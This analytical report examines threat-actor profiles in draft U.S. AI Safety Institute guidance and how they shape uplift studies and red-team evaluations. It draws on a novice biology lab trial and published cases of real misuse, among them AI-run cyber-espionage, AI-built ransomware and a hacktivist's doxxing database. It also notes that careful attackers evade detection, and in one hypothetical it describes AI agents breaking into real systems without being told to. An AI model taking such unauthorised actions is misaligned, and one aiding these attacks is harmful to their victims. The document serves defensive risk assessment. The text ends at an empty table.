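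The usual reply is that ranking requires only relative values. SaferAI's researchers likewise consider their results more useful for setting priorities than as absolute figures. Relative values work well when the developer compares two kinds of help for the same actor. If it wants to know whether exploit-writing or better phishing emails would help ransomware groups more, the number of groups is the same in both estimates and cancels out, unless one kind of help would also lead more people to become attackers.

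The reply is weaker when comparing different actors, because the developer needs to know the ratio of their attempts, though it may not need an exact figure. In the example of the state and the small group, with equal harm, the group ranks higher unless the state makes more than four and a half times as many attempts. If experts agree that the ratio is well below that, the ranking holds even though nobody knows the number of attempts. If they think it could be anywhere from one to ten, the ranking is uncertain, and the developer should test for both actors.

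Relative values are also reliable only if the errors are similar for every profile. The simulated experts' low estimates of quantities would not affect a ranking if they were equally low in all nine scenarios, but SaferAI could check how low they were in only one. An estimate that is 70% too low for one profile and correct for another could easily reverse their order.

A correct ranking shows which profile is worst, but not whether the risk is acceptable. The second draft dropped the first draft's thresholds for each profile, which makes this question less prominent, but a developer still has to answer it before releasing a model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to help set thresholds. These networks, which SaferAI also uses, link uncertain quantities so that a change in one updates the others. They make it easier to see how much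 a guess about intent affects the final figure, but someone still has to make that guess.

In the second draft, the institute tells developers to recognize areas of "uncertainty and sensitivity" when they use their assessments. For intent, a developer could rank the profiles using the lowest plausible number of attempts for every actor, then the highest, and then mixed cases with one actor at its lowest and another at its highest. Any profile that reaches the top in one of these rankings is worth testing, and a profile that stays near the bottom in all of them can wait.

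## Turning a profile into an evaluation

A developer should first test its model against the profiles it ranks highest. For each test, it has to decide who takes part, how long they have, which version of the model they use, what they try to do, and what to compare the results with. A good profile determines most of these choices. The U.S. AI Safety Institute links profiles to these choices in the second draft, but spreads the links across the main text and both appendices.

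### Which part of the profile decides what

The table applies all five links to the ransomware group and the intelligence service from the earlier examples. The entries for the two actors are illustrative.

| Part of the profile | Choice in the test | Ransomware group | Intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Participants | IT workers who have never written an exploit | Experienced vulnerability researchers |
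| Time and money | Time limit and computing budget | Several weeks, a few thousand dollars | Many months, a large budget |
| Access to the model | Version tested | The public version, with its safeguards | The stolen weights, with the safeguards removed |
| Chain of tasks | Test task | Write a working exploit for software like a hospital's | Copy files from a monitored network without setting off an alarm |
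| Existing tools | Control condition | Free hacking tools and older AI models | The service's own tools and older AI models |

The most explicit link is between the threat actor's skill and the study's participants. The U.S. AI Safety Institute writes in its advice on uplift studies that "Participant expertise levels are meant to match threat actor profiles" (second draft, p. 39). It suggests checking skill with a preliminary test instead of relying on self-reports. Under Practice 4.2 of both drafts, the developer also compares the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant threat actor.

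A mismatch in skill can distort the result in either direction. An expert may get more out of a model than a novice would, because the expert notices wrong answers. But an expert may also succeed without the model, so the test shows no uplift even though a novice would have gained a lot.

Page 39 also covers time limits. A study meant to represent a malicious actor should match that actor's deadlines, and evaluators who have only hours for work that would take weeks should make the task smaller. People in laboratory studies need enough time to try more than once, since they usually improve a lot after their first failures.

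An attacker's budget matters most when an AI agent does the work. On page 54, in the cyber appendix, the institute suggests that evaluators estimate how much an attacker would be willing to pay to run the model. Suppose a model finds a usable flaw in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $20. Suppose also that the attempts are independent and the attacker can tell which one worked. An attacker with $100 can make five attempts and has about a 23% chance of at least one success. An attacker with $2,000 can make 100 attempts and has a chance of over 99%. Reporting only the 5% rate would leave out this effect of budget.

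Under Practice 4.2, the developer considers every level of access an actor might have, from limited use through the developer's servers to possession of the weights, and finds the lowest level at which the red team succeeds. If the team succeeds only with the weights, the ransomware group is a much smaller worry, provided the developer keeps the weights secure. In the second draft, the institute also suggests testing the model with and without safeguards, and inside a finished product.

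The drafts differ on the actor's access in Practice 4.1, which covers capability tests. In the first, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to assess what an actor could do with the model's weights and the ability to connect the model to other tools. The second draft drops that assumption about access and recommends eliciting capabilities by any suitable means. A developer following it therefore has a greater need for a profile that specifies the actor's access.

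The test task comes from the chain of tasks. In both drafts, the documentation for Practice 4.1 includes a list of the tasks the developer used to evaluate each threat profile and an analysis of how those tasks relate to the developer's concerns. According to the cyber appendix (pages 49 and 50), evaluators should start from examples of real work that fits the misuse scenario and consider how the actor would use the model. An attacker might ask it for help one step at a time or leave an agent to run alone, and the test should copy whichever is expected. Evaluators should also consider which defences the model would face, because an exploit that works on an undefended test machine may fail against software that watches for intruders.

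The chain also affects the form of an uplift study. The institute describes open-ended studies, in which participants get a goal but no instructions, and studies in which they get a protocol containing deliberate errors. The first kind suits an actor who has to work out a method, and the second suits one who has found instructions but cannot make them work. If the profile describes a small group, evaluators can test teams of two or three people.

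Existing tools are the weakest link of the five. Neither version of Practice 4.1 mentions a control group. The marginal-risk baseline in Practice 1.3 implies one, and the chemical and biological appendix gives the internet and bioinformatics software as examples of what people can already use. But a control group without any AI would show only how much AI helps in general, which is also the limitation of SaferAI's baseline. A study could also show what the new model adds if it had three groups: one without AI, one with an existing model and one with the new model.

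NIST's 2026 draft on evaluating uplift covers the same kind of study, so evaluators should check it before relying on page 39.

### What the test task can show

Evaluators often cannot use the real misuse task because it is too dangerous, too expensive or illegal. Appendix C of the second draft describes five ways a test task can relate to the misuse task. The last two columns of the table below extend the institute's descriptions to cover both outcomes.

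| Relation | The institute's example | If the model does well | If the model does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close match | Breaking into a real IT system with permission | An actor like the one tested could probably do the same | The model probably doesn't enable this task for that actor |
| Safe proxy | Helping someone make a harmless agent with properties similar to a dangerous one | Almost as informative, if both tasks need the same abilities | The same |
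| Subtask | Finding and fixing a simple flaw in malware | The model helps with that step | The model is unlikely to manage the whole chain |
| Similar capabilities | Studying ordinary use of models in biology laboratories | Some evidence of risk, depending on the similarity | Some reassurance, depending on the similarity |
| Simpler task | Finding security flaws in short pieces of code | Very little: a harder test is needed | The harder misuse task is probably out of reach |

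The first two relations can support an absolute conclusion, meaning a direct estimate of what the model could do in the real world. A test that only requires similar capabilities is usually better suited to comparing models. The institute's example is "capture the flag" challenges, in which a hacker breaks into a small system to find a hidden string of text. Designers make these challenges solvable and entertaining, so a high score doesn't show how often a model would succeed against real software. But a new model that scores below those already on the market is probably no better than they are at finding real flaws.

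The institute says that weak performance on a subtask can be a strong sign that a model won't manage the whole attack. That is true of an agent working alone, but it may not be true of a model helping a person. The ransomware group in the profile, for example, already rents software that locks files, so it loses nothing if the model cannot write such software. A failed subtask is reassuring only if the actor needs the model's help with that step and has no way around it. Evaluators should therefore choose subtasks from the steps that currently block the actor.

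Simple tests are becoming less useful. Under Practice 4.1 of both drafts, a developer can start with cheap, automated tests and move on to more expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. This saves a lot of work when a model fails the cheap tests. But the U.S. AI Safety Institute concedes in the chemical and biological appendix that the strongest models often match human experts on tasks simpler than misuse. For example, the evaluation organization METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. When a model scores that well, the developer can't draw a conclusion about risk from the result and has to move on to the next test.

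A proxy task can also be harder than the real one, in which case a model could fail the test and still be dangerous. In Practice 4.2 of the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore wants proxy tasks to be at least as easy as the harm they stand for, after allowing for the difficulty that safeguards add. In the first draft, the institute instead wanted developers to discuss in their documentation the possibility that their test tasks were harder than the real ones.

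The similarity of two tasks is a matter of judgement. For chemical and biological misuse, the institute suggests that developers ask scientific and national security experts to check the comparison, and that they use several comparable tasks, which are unlikely to all mislead in the same way. A developer can also state which of the five relations each of its tests has to the misuse task. This small addition to a report would stop readers from treating a quiz score as the result of a laboratory trial.

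### When the red team is weaker than the attacker

A developer can rarely hire a red team that matches the actor in the profile. The team might have two weeks while the attacker has six months, or lack a specialist the attacker employs. In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute says a developer should verify that an adequately resourced red team cannot misuse the model to justify claiming that an actor is unlikely to be able to. In the second draft, the institute recommends evaluating whether such a team can misuse the model, but does not tie the result to a particular claim.

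Even a modest difference in time can matter a great deal. Suppose a red team has a 10% chance of getting past a model's safeguards in two weeks. It will fail nine times out of ten, and the developer may well conclude that the safeguards hold. An attacking group of the same size and skill with 26 weeks has thirteen such periods. If its chance in each is also 10%, it will succeed with a probability of

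1 − 0.9¹³ ≈ 0.75

The figures are invented, and real chances would change over time, since the group might run out of ideas or learn from its failures. But one failed exercise is poor evidence about an attacker with far more time.

Both drafts describe ways to make up for the gap before the test starts. The developer can give the red team more resources or more access to the model, make the task easier, or split a complicated task into pieces. The right choice depends on what the team lacks. Access to a version without safeguards saves the time an attacker would spend getting around them, so it helps a team that is short of time. A team with no virologist would still need one, or a task that doesn't require one. Splitting the task helps a team that cannot finish a long chain of steps, but success at each piece does not show that anyone could connect them, as the section on attack steps explained.

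These remedies can give the red team too much of an advantage. If a team with full access to the weights succeeds at an easier task, the developer has learned little about what a criminal using the public version could do. The developer would then have to repeat the exercise, giving the team fewer advantages each time, until it failed.

In the first draft, the developer explicitly accounts for any remaining gap when interpreting the exercise. The second draft's Practice 4.2 drops this instruction, though Practice 4.1 keeps a similar one for capability tests. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also recommends a *margin of safety*, a buffer between the risk a developer measures before release and the risk it expects in the real world. According to the glossary, this margin could account for malicious actors' additional time, resources and knowledge. In the example above, the developer would act as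 if the safeguards had failed unless it had other evidence that they would hold for six months.

Attackers also learn from each other. Somebody may publish a way around a safeguard the week after the red team finishes, and every actor then benefits, however unskilled. Under the first draft, the developer states the period over which the results are meant to apply. Under the second, the developer only considers what may become public and how quickly it could fix a flaw. The earlier version is better because the developer then knows when to run the exercise again.

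Both drafts recommend giving the team a clear goal, incentives to succeed, and protection from legal action for breaking the model's terms of service. The first draft relies on external experts who are independent of the developer, while the second treats independence as one factor among several in choosing the team.

Under both drafts, the developer records the team's expertise, resources and time, but need not record which actor the team stood for or how large the gap between the two was. A developer could add both in one sentence, such as "This team stands for a criminal group without vulnerability researchers, but had two weeks instead of six months."

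### How many participants a study needs

Uplift studies need enough people to tell a real effect from chance. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wants samples large enough to rule out effects that would be concerning, and suggests publishing the calculation behind the sample size. It gives no formula. A common one, for comparing the share of people who succeed in two equal groups, is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

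Here n is the number of people in each group, p₁ is the share who succeed without the model, and p₂ is the share who succeed with it. The value of z₁ depends on how often the researchers will accept a false alarm. It is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. The value of z₂ depends on how often they want to detect a real effect. It is 0.84 for 80% power, which means detecting an effect of the chosen size 80% of the time. The first term is then about 7.85.

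Suppose a developer is worried about novices, and expects 5% of them to complete a laboratory task without the model. It wants to detect a rise to 20%:

7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.16) / 0.15² ≈ 73 people per group

For trained biologists, it might expect 40% to succeed without the model and want to detect a rise to 55%:

7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.15² ≈ 170 people per group

All four success rates are invented. The rise is 15 percentage points in both cases, but the second study needs more than twice as many people, because chance affects a success rate more when the rate is near 50%. Recruiting them would also be much harder, since a developer can find 146 undergraduates in most large cities but might struggle to find 340 biologists with the right training and several free weeks.

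The comparison reverses if the developer cares about a doubling instead of a fixed rise.

| Actor | Success without the model | Success with the model | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, rise of 15 points | 5% | 20% | 73 |
| Trained biologist, rise of 15 points | 40% | 55% | About 170 |
| Novice, success doubles | 5% | 10% | 432 |
| Trained biologist, success doubles | 40% | 80% | 20 |

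(The formula is only approximate for groups as small as 20.)

The developer therefore has to choose both the actor and the effect before deciding how large the study should be, and it should base the choice of effect on the risk assessment. If many people might attempt the attack, even a rise from 5% to 10% could be alarming, and a study with 73 people in each group would probably miss it.

Profiles of groups require even larger studies. If the actor is a team of three, each team counts as one result, so a study with 73 teams in each of its two arms would need 438 people.

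An average can also hide the most worrying participants. The institute recommends looking closely at people who do exceptionally well, since they could represent a serious risk even if most participants gained little. A model that turned one novice in a hundred into a competent virologist would barely change the average. But a study that gave the model to 73 people would have only about an even chance of including at least one such person, so researchers should examine how the best participants worked as well as count them.

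### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest published test of this kind gives some idea of how hard these choices are. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI models help people with almost no laboratory experience do the kind of work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial ran for eight weeks from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

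The researchers recruited 153 people, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most (81%) were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. After giving them four hours of training in using AI models, the researchers randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use the internet and 77 to a group that could also use AI models. The second group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers blocked AI tools for the first group, and messaging and email for everyone.

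Participants worked alone on five tasks:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately
- keeping human cells alive and growing
- assembling pieces of DNA
- producing a harmless virus
- measuring the amount of a particular RNA in a sample

The participants received goals but no instructions. They had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

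The main measure was how many people completed all three middle tasks. Only nine did, four with AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%), a difference that could easily have been due to chance. If one more person with AI had finished, the rates would have been almost identical.

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Completed the cell task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
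| Completed the cell task, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The cell task showed the clearest sign of help. The difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant among all participants (P = 0.059), but it was among regular attenders (P = 0.025). People with AI also finished the task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, but with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI models like these may therefore give a novice modest help. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, but it cannot show that there was no effect.

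The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. They calculated that about 75 people per group would give 90% power in a one-sided test. A separate panel of experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, which was also far too high. With a control rate of 6.6%, detecting a doubling with 80% power would take about 318 people per group, according to the formula above. The researchers suggest larger pilot studies, or longer trials that give people time to finish.

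Participants did not always use the models well. They got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what went wrong. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at the cell task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

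### Which actor the trial represents

In the institute's categories, the participants were closest to the lone actor with limited expertise. They differed from that actor in ways that affect the result:

- They had a fully equipped laboratory, and the researchers supplied the materials. A real novice would first have to find both, so the trial measured technical barriers and left out most operational ones.
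- They had 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study the tasks at home. A determined person could spend far longer.
- They worked alone. Two novices who shared what they learned might do better.
- They did the tasks separately and did not have to join them into one project, and the researchers had simplified the DNA task.
- They used models without the usual filters. Somebody using the public versions would first have to get past these.

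The first, fourth and fifth differences made the work easier than a real attempt, while the second and third made it harder. The trial doesn't show which set matters more. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

The trial is weak evidence about the uplift a trained biologist would get. Someone who already knows how to grow cells would gain nothing from help with that task, but could recognize a wrong DNA sequence, correct it, and ask a better question. The uplift could be larger or smaller than in the trial, and only a study of trained people would show which. The trial is even weaker evidence about a state programme with its own laboratories and specialists. A developer that cited this result to dismiss profiles of either actor would be relying on a test of people with different skills and resources.

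In Appendix C's terms, making a harmless virus is a safe proxy for making a dangerous one, and the separate tasks are subtasks of a longer chain. The low completion rates are less reassuring because some participants ran out of time rather than ideas, and the AI group had got further at almost every step. The control condition shows what AI in general added in 2025, but a developer deciding whether to release another model usually needs to know what that model would add to those already in use.

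A computer-based study suggests the opposite, which shows how much the choice of task matters. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-related questions and problems. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four sets with expert results for comparison, novices with AI beat experts without it. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help.

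The two results are compatible because answering a question about an experiment is a different step from carrying it out. The computer study may be the better guide to the risk from an actor who can get someone else to do the laboratory work. But it would badly overstate the risk from a novice working alone, since most of Hong and colleagues' participants could not finish the laboratory work even with AI.

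Better laboratory results would not raise the risk of an attack by the same proportion either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The difference is plausible, since a novice with new skills would still need a laboratory, materials and a reason to attack.

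Nobody knows whether repeating the trial would produce a similar result. Brief web searches found no later laboratory trial with newer models, though one may exist. The models in this trial date from mid-2025. Two, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived only in its last weeks, so most of the work relied on older ones. A developer assessing a model released at the end of 2026 could use the trial's design and observed success rates to plan a new study, but could not use the trial's result as evidence that the new model is safe.

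## Checking and updating profiles against observed misuse

A developer writes its threat profiles before it trains the model, so they are forecasts, and some will be wrong. Studies like the laboratory trial can correct a forecast of what novices could do with a model's help, but not of who will try to misuse the model or why. The developer needs records of actual misuse to check those forecasts, and AI companies now publish some of these records in threat reports.

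### What the developer should update

The U.S. AI Safety Institute spreads its advice on observed misuse across several practices in the second draft:

| Practice | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | Collects information on how people misuse proxy models and how useful those models are for harmful tasks |
| 1.2 | Bases profiles on real data, case studies or expert opinion, and plans how to add new ones |
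| 1.3 | Compares past risk predictions with the actual impact of proxy models, and updates estimates as evidence arrives or society becomes more or less vulnerable |
| 4.1 | Compares test results with what proxy models have done in the real world |
| 6.1 | Monitors its own deployments and works with hosting platforms, researchers and police to track incidents |
| 6.2 | Plans how the misuse it finds will affect later development and release decisions |

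The draft guidance connects monitoring to actor profiles only in its appendices. In the main text, Practice 1.2 mentions future research as the source of new profiles, and Practice 6.1 doesn't mention profiles. The cyber appendix suggests continually updating actor profiles as details emerge from real misuse. The chemical and biological appendix also counts legitimate use as evidence, since a model that speeds up beneficial research may also speed up harmful research.

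NIST doesn't say how often to review the profiles or what should trigger a review. A developer could review them before every major release and whenever it bans an actor that no profile describes.

The comparison in Practice 1.3 is also too narrow, because it covers the risk assessment but not the profile behind it. Suppose a developer predicted that 20 skilled groups would use its model to break into companies, and 20 amateurs did so instead. The predicted and actual harm might match closely, even though the developer had recruited the wrong people for its uplift study. The developer would learn more by checking each field of the profile against what happened. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show what this check could find. The prior profile for each case is hypothetical and uses the institute's categories.

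### A state group with ordinary tools

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002, targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

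The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to find and exploit flaws, collect passwords, move through networks and sort the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as starting an attack or using stolen passwords. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operators spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The operators also had to check its results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery.

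According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), a news story about the campaign, the company had "high confidence" in its attribution. The company's own report doesn't give the evidence, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

GTG-1002's motive places it among state actors engaged in espionage, but its sophistication is harder to classify. The institute separates groups that use zero-days or custom tools from those that rely on ready-made tools. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source security-testing tools, and its custom work mainly connected those tools to the model.

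The field most likely to have been wrong is the model's relevance to each task. In the earlier example, the intelligence service needed a very reliable model to help it move through a network unnoticed. GTG-1002 gave similar work to a model that made mistakes, and had people check the results. In January 2024, the NCSC forecast that AI would give states minimal help with this step over the next two years, which also looks too low. The campaign doesn't quite refute that forecast, because a skilled group may have gained only labour, though that labour let a few people run several intrusions at once.

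### A ransomware seller with basic coding skills

The ransomware group in the earlier examples rents the software that locks its victims' files. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal "with only basic coding skills" who sold AI-generated ransomware. *Based on Anthropic’s August 2025 Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), a summary on a security blog, places the seller in the United Kingdom and says they seemed unable to build the complex components alone.

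Claude supplied the missing expertise. The finished kits included encryption and features for avoiding detection, according to Forrester's *Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware*. The seller still had to find customers on dark-web forums, and those customers had to break into organizations and collect the ransoms.

The published accounts rightly make only cautious claims about the seller's skill. Anthropic could see what the seller asked for, but a person who asks a model to write everything may be unskilled or simply lazy.

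Here, the actor field would have been wrong. The ransomware group's profile rates the model's help with locking files as low, so an evaluator could reasonably skip that test, but locking files was this seller's main obstacle. A developer would have needed a separate profile for suppliers that allowed for beginners. The institute lists groups that sell zero-days or access to hacked networks, but it treats custom-built tools as a sign of sophistication. That sign would have misled a developer in both cases, because the state group used ordinary tools and the beginner produced new ones.

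### One hacktivist and 42 targets

In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against European political parties, media organizations, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the actor, labeled GTG-50029, had 42 targets and got into at least 14 of them.

The actor used Claude to help develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. The exploit worked on at least four sites. The actor also used Claude to build a search engine for tens of millions of rows of personal data, much of it from earlier breaches. Visitors could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement.

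Anthropic says the campaign was among the most autonomous it saw, with AI agents working for hours or days on several victims at once. Across Anthropic's cyber cases, though, people were still heavily involved in choosing targets and reviewing results. Anthropic attributes the whole campaign to one person, whom it doesn't name. The targets and the search engine make the political motive easy to believe.

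"Hacktivist" is one of the institute's categories, so a developer might well have had a profile for this actor, but it would probably have been wrong about the harm. A year earlier, its writer might have expected defaced websites and short outages, not a searchable list of people's political affiliations. The writer might also have assumed that unknown software flaws (zero-days) were too expensive for hacktivists.

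The profile would also have underestimated the actor's budget. The campaign ran for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, who paid for the computing. A test that limited the model to the computing a hobbyist could afford would have understated this actor's abilities.

### A scientist with unknown aims

Developers have much less evidence for checking chemical and biological profiles. Anthropic believes its September 2026 report was the first in which a company published evidence of potential misuse of its platform for biological weapons. The users in all five of the report's cases were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm.

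One user was a researcher outside the United States studying how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work can help scientists recognize a dangerous natural strain, but it can also produce knowledge that would help someone create one. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about designing the study, analyzing the data and writing up the research. The experiments were left to people, and the project seemed to be at a very early stage. The researcher used two weaker models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judged their help to be limited and mainly clerical.

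This person's skills match the institute's profile of an individual with advanced scientific training. But that profile describes a malicious actor, and nobody outside the project knows what the research was for. The researcher may not know either. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought their work was basic or defensive science.

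The profile would again be wrong about the actor, but for a different reason. A developer would have to decide whether to profile the scientist or the institution that could use the results. The scientist might have a few colleagues and no wish to hurt anyone, while the institution might have a government's money and purposes that the scientist never hears about. The developer could write a profile for each and note that it can't tell from the conversations which one applies.

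### Should sophistication stay in the profile?

Anthropic concludes from its cyber cases that intent now distinguishes state groups from other attackers better than sophistication does, because AI has given both access to the same advanced capabilities. The ransomware seller and the hacktivist partly support this, but a state-linked case in the same report suggests that differences remain. GTG-20006, a Russian espionage actor, had malware for Windows, Android and iOS, and compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests, a more elaborate operation than anything the hacktivist did. Anthropic also acknowledges that a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

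Sophistication still matters for uplift because it affects how much an actor has left to gain. But the U.S. AI Safety Institute counts access to expertise as part of sophistication, and a capable model is a source of expertise. If a developer gives the ransomware seller only one sophistication rating, readers can't tell whether it describes the seller with or without Claude. Separate ratings for each case would show the change the profile is supposed to capture.

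It can be just as hard to tell who sponsors an attacker. Anthropic describes another espionage operation, GTG-10007, that targeted roughly 50 organizations and gathered material in line with state intelligence priorities. Two of its operators were undergraduates at a Chinese university. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for an offensive hacking job. Anthropic doesn't say a government directed them. They could have been working for the state, hoping to work for it, or selling what they found, and each possibility implies different resources and a different goal.

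### What developers' threat reports leave out

Published cases are a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases. Its study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 gives a broader count. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of those accounts used AI for offensive tools such as malware. This figure could help a developer choose which tasks to test, but it is less informative about actors, because one person may hold several accounts and a group may share one.

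The larger problem is that a developer can count only the misuse it detects. Anthropic notes in its discussion of biology that people who openly state a harmful purpose are often not very sophisticated, while more capable actors can hide theirs. Detected cases will therefore tend to overrepresent careless actors.

Suppose a developer catches half of the careless actors on its service but only one in twenty of the careful ones. The figures are invented. If it bans 50 careless actors and 5 careful ones, the careless appear to outnumber the careful ten to one. The actual numbers are equal:

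50 / 0.5 = 100 and 5 / 0.05 = 100

A developer that updated its profiles only from the bans would shift its testing towards careless actors and might drop the others. In Practice 6.1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends periodically checking how well detection works, including through red-teaming. If red teams imitated different types of actor, the developer could estimate a detection rate for each type and correct its counts. Without these estimates, the developer should not delete a profile just because it has never caught anyone who fits it.

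Even when a developer catches misuse, it sees only part of the operation. In October 2026, OpenAI banned Russian accounts involved in influence campaigns in Latin America. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and AI-generated propaganda was a minority of their work. A profile based on the assumption that operators use the model to write propaganda would have missed its main use. The reports were also unreliable. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI couldn't corroborate all the activities they described, and that the operators had tried to take credit for incidents they weren't involved in. A developer that used these reports as case data without checking them could overestimate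 the harm.

Misuse of open-weight models leaves much less evidence. Anyone can download and run these models, so the developer has no accounts to ban or conversations to examine. Anthropic found that a China-based actor building targeting software for electronic warfare also ran a model on an internal network. If the actor had used only that model, and not Claude as well, it would not have appeared in Anthropic's report.

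The institute suggests that developers of open-weight models keep a channel for reports of misuse and work with the platforms that host the models. Developers can also offer a model through their own servers before releasing its weights, which gives them time to see how people misuse it and revise the profiles. This is worth doing because they can't recall the weights after release, though attackers can avoid being observed by waiting to download the model.

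The evidence also comes late. Anthropic published its report on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), but one of its cases, a network of fake news sites, began in mid-2025. Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's most capable model families, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's cases are therefore best read as evidence about proxy models. They can show that a profile underestimated an actor, but not that a stronger model would be equally limited if the same actor used it.

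### Harm without a malicious user

Suppose AI agents being tested for hacking ability break into another company's real systems without being told to. A profile under Practice 1.2 requires a threat actor who may misuse the model, and this attack has none. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's second draft covers only deliberate misuse, so a developer could follow it completely and still have no profile for such a case. This exclusion is awkward because the draft's definition of a dual-use foundation model includes models that could evade human control through deception. A developer could still use most of the profile's fields by listing the AI system in place of the actor, recording its access and assigned goal instead of a motive, and tracing the tasks that lead to harm.

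## Whether the profiles are detailed enough to design evaluations from

A threat profile has enough detail if an evaluator can design a test from it without having to phone the person who wrote it. The evaluator needs to find six things in it:

- the actor's skill, in terms a recruiter could check
- the time and money the actor would spend
- the actor's access to the model, and the other tools the actor would use
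- the task, with a criterion for success
- how well the actor would do without the model
- the result that would change a decision, such as whether to release the model

A small omission from a profile can greatly change an evaluation's result. In pilot studies by the American and British AI safety institutes, models did better on DNA and protein tasks when they could run code and use biology software. An evaluator who doesn't know what tools the actor has could therefore test a much weaker system than the one the actor would use.

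"Vulnerability discovery" is also too vague a task to design an evaluation from. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out in the cyber appendix that a model's skill at finding errors in how software manages memory may be a poor predictor of its skill at finding design flaws in login systems.

The success criterion needs the same care. A "working exploit" could mean one that runs once on the evaluator's own machine or one that works nine times out of ten against a monitored server. Appendix C describes three ways to grade an attempt: compare the answer with a known correct one, have an expert apply a rubric, or check whether the attempt had the intended effect. These methods can give different results. An expert might approve laboratory instructions that fail in practice, so the institute suggests checking experts' ratings against uplift studies where possible.

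### A profile with all six

This profile of the ransomware group from the earlier examples has everything on the list. All the details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Skill | Two network administrators who have never written an exploit |
| Time and money | Six weeks, and $3,000 for computing |
| Access and tools | An ordinary paid account with the safeguards on, and free hacking tools |
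| Task and criterion | Take control of a test copy of hospital software in at least 8 of 10 runs |
| Without the new model | 5% of such teams succeed, using free tools and last year's AI models |
| Decisive result | If the measured success rate rises by 10.5 percentage points or more, only verified users get help with exploits |

The last entry is lower than the increase the developer is worried about, which is 15 points. Suppose the evaluator tests 73 teams with the model and 73 without it, the number that the earlier formula gives for detecting a rise from 5% to 20%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 5 percentage points:

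√[(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 73] ≈ 0.053

If the true rise is exactly 15 points, the study will measure less than that about half the time, so a developer that acted only on a measured rise of at least 15 points would miss the danger about half the time. With a cut-off of 10.5 points, it would miss the danger in about one in five studies. A profile should give both the feared increase and the cut-off, because an evaluator who sees only the increase could easily use it as the cut-off.

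### How the drafts score

The table below scores the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance on each item. A 2 means the institute includes the item in its advice on writing profiles. A 1 means it covers only part of the item, or raises it only at another stage, such as red-teaming. A 0 means the item is missing, in which case the quotation is the closest passage. The scores are a judgement, and the quotations come from the first and second drafts.

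| Item | First draft | Second draft, main text | Chemical and biological appendix | Cyber appendix |
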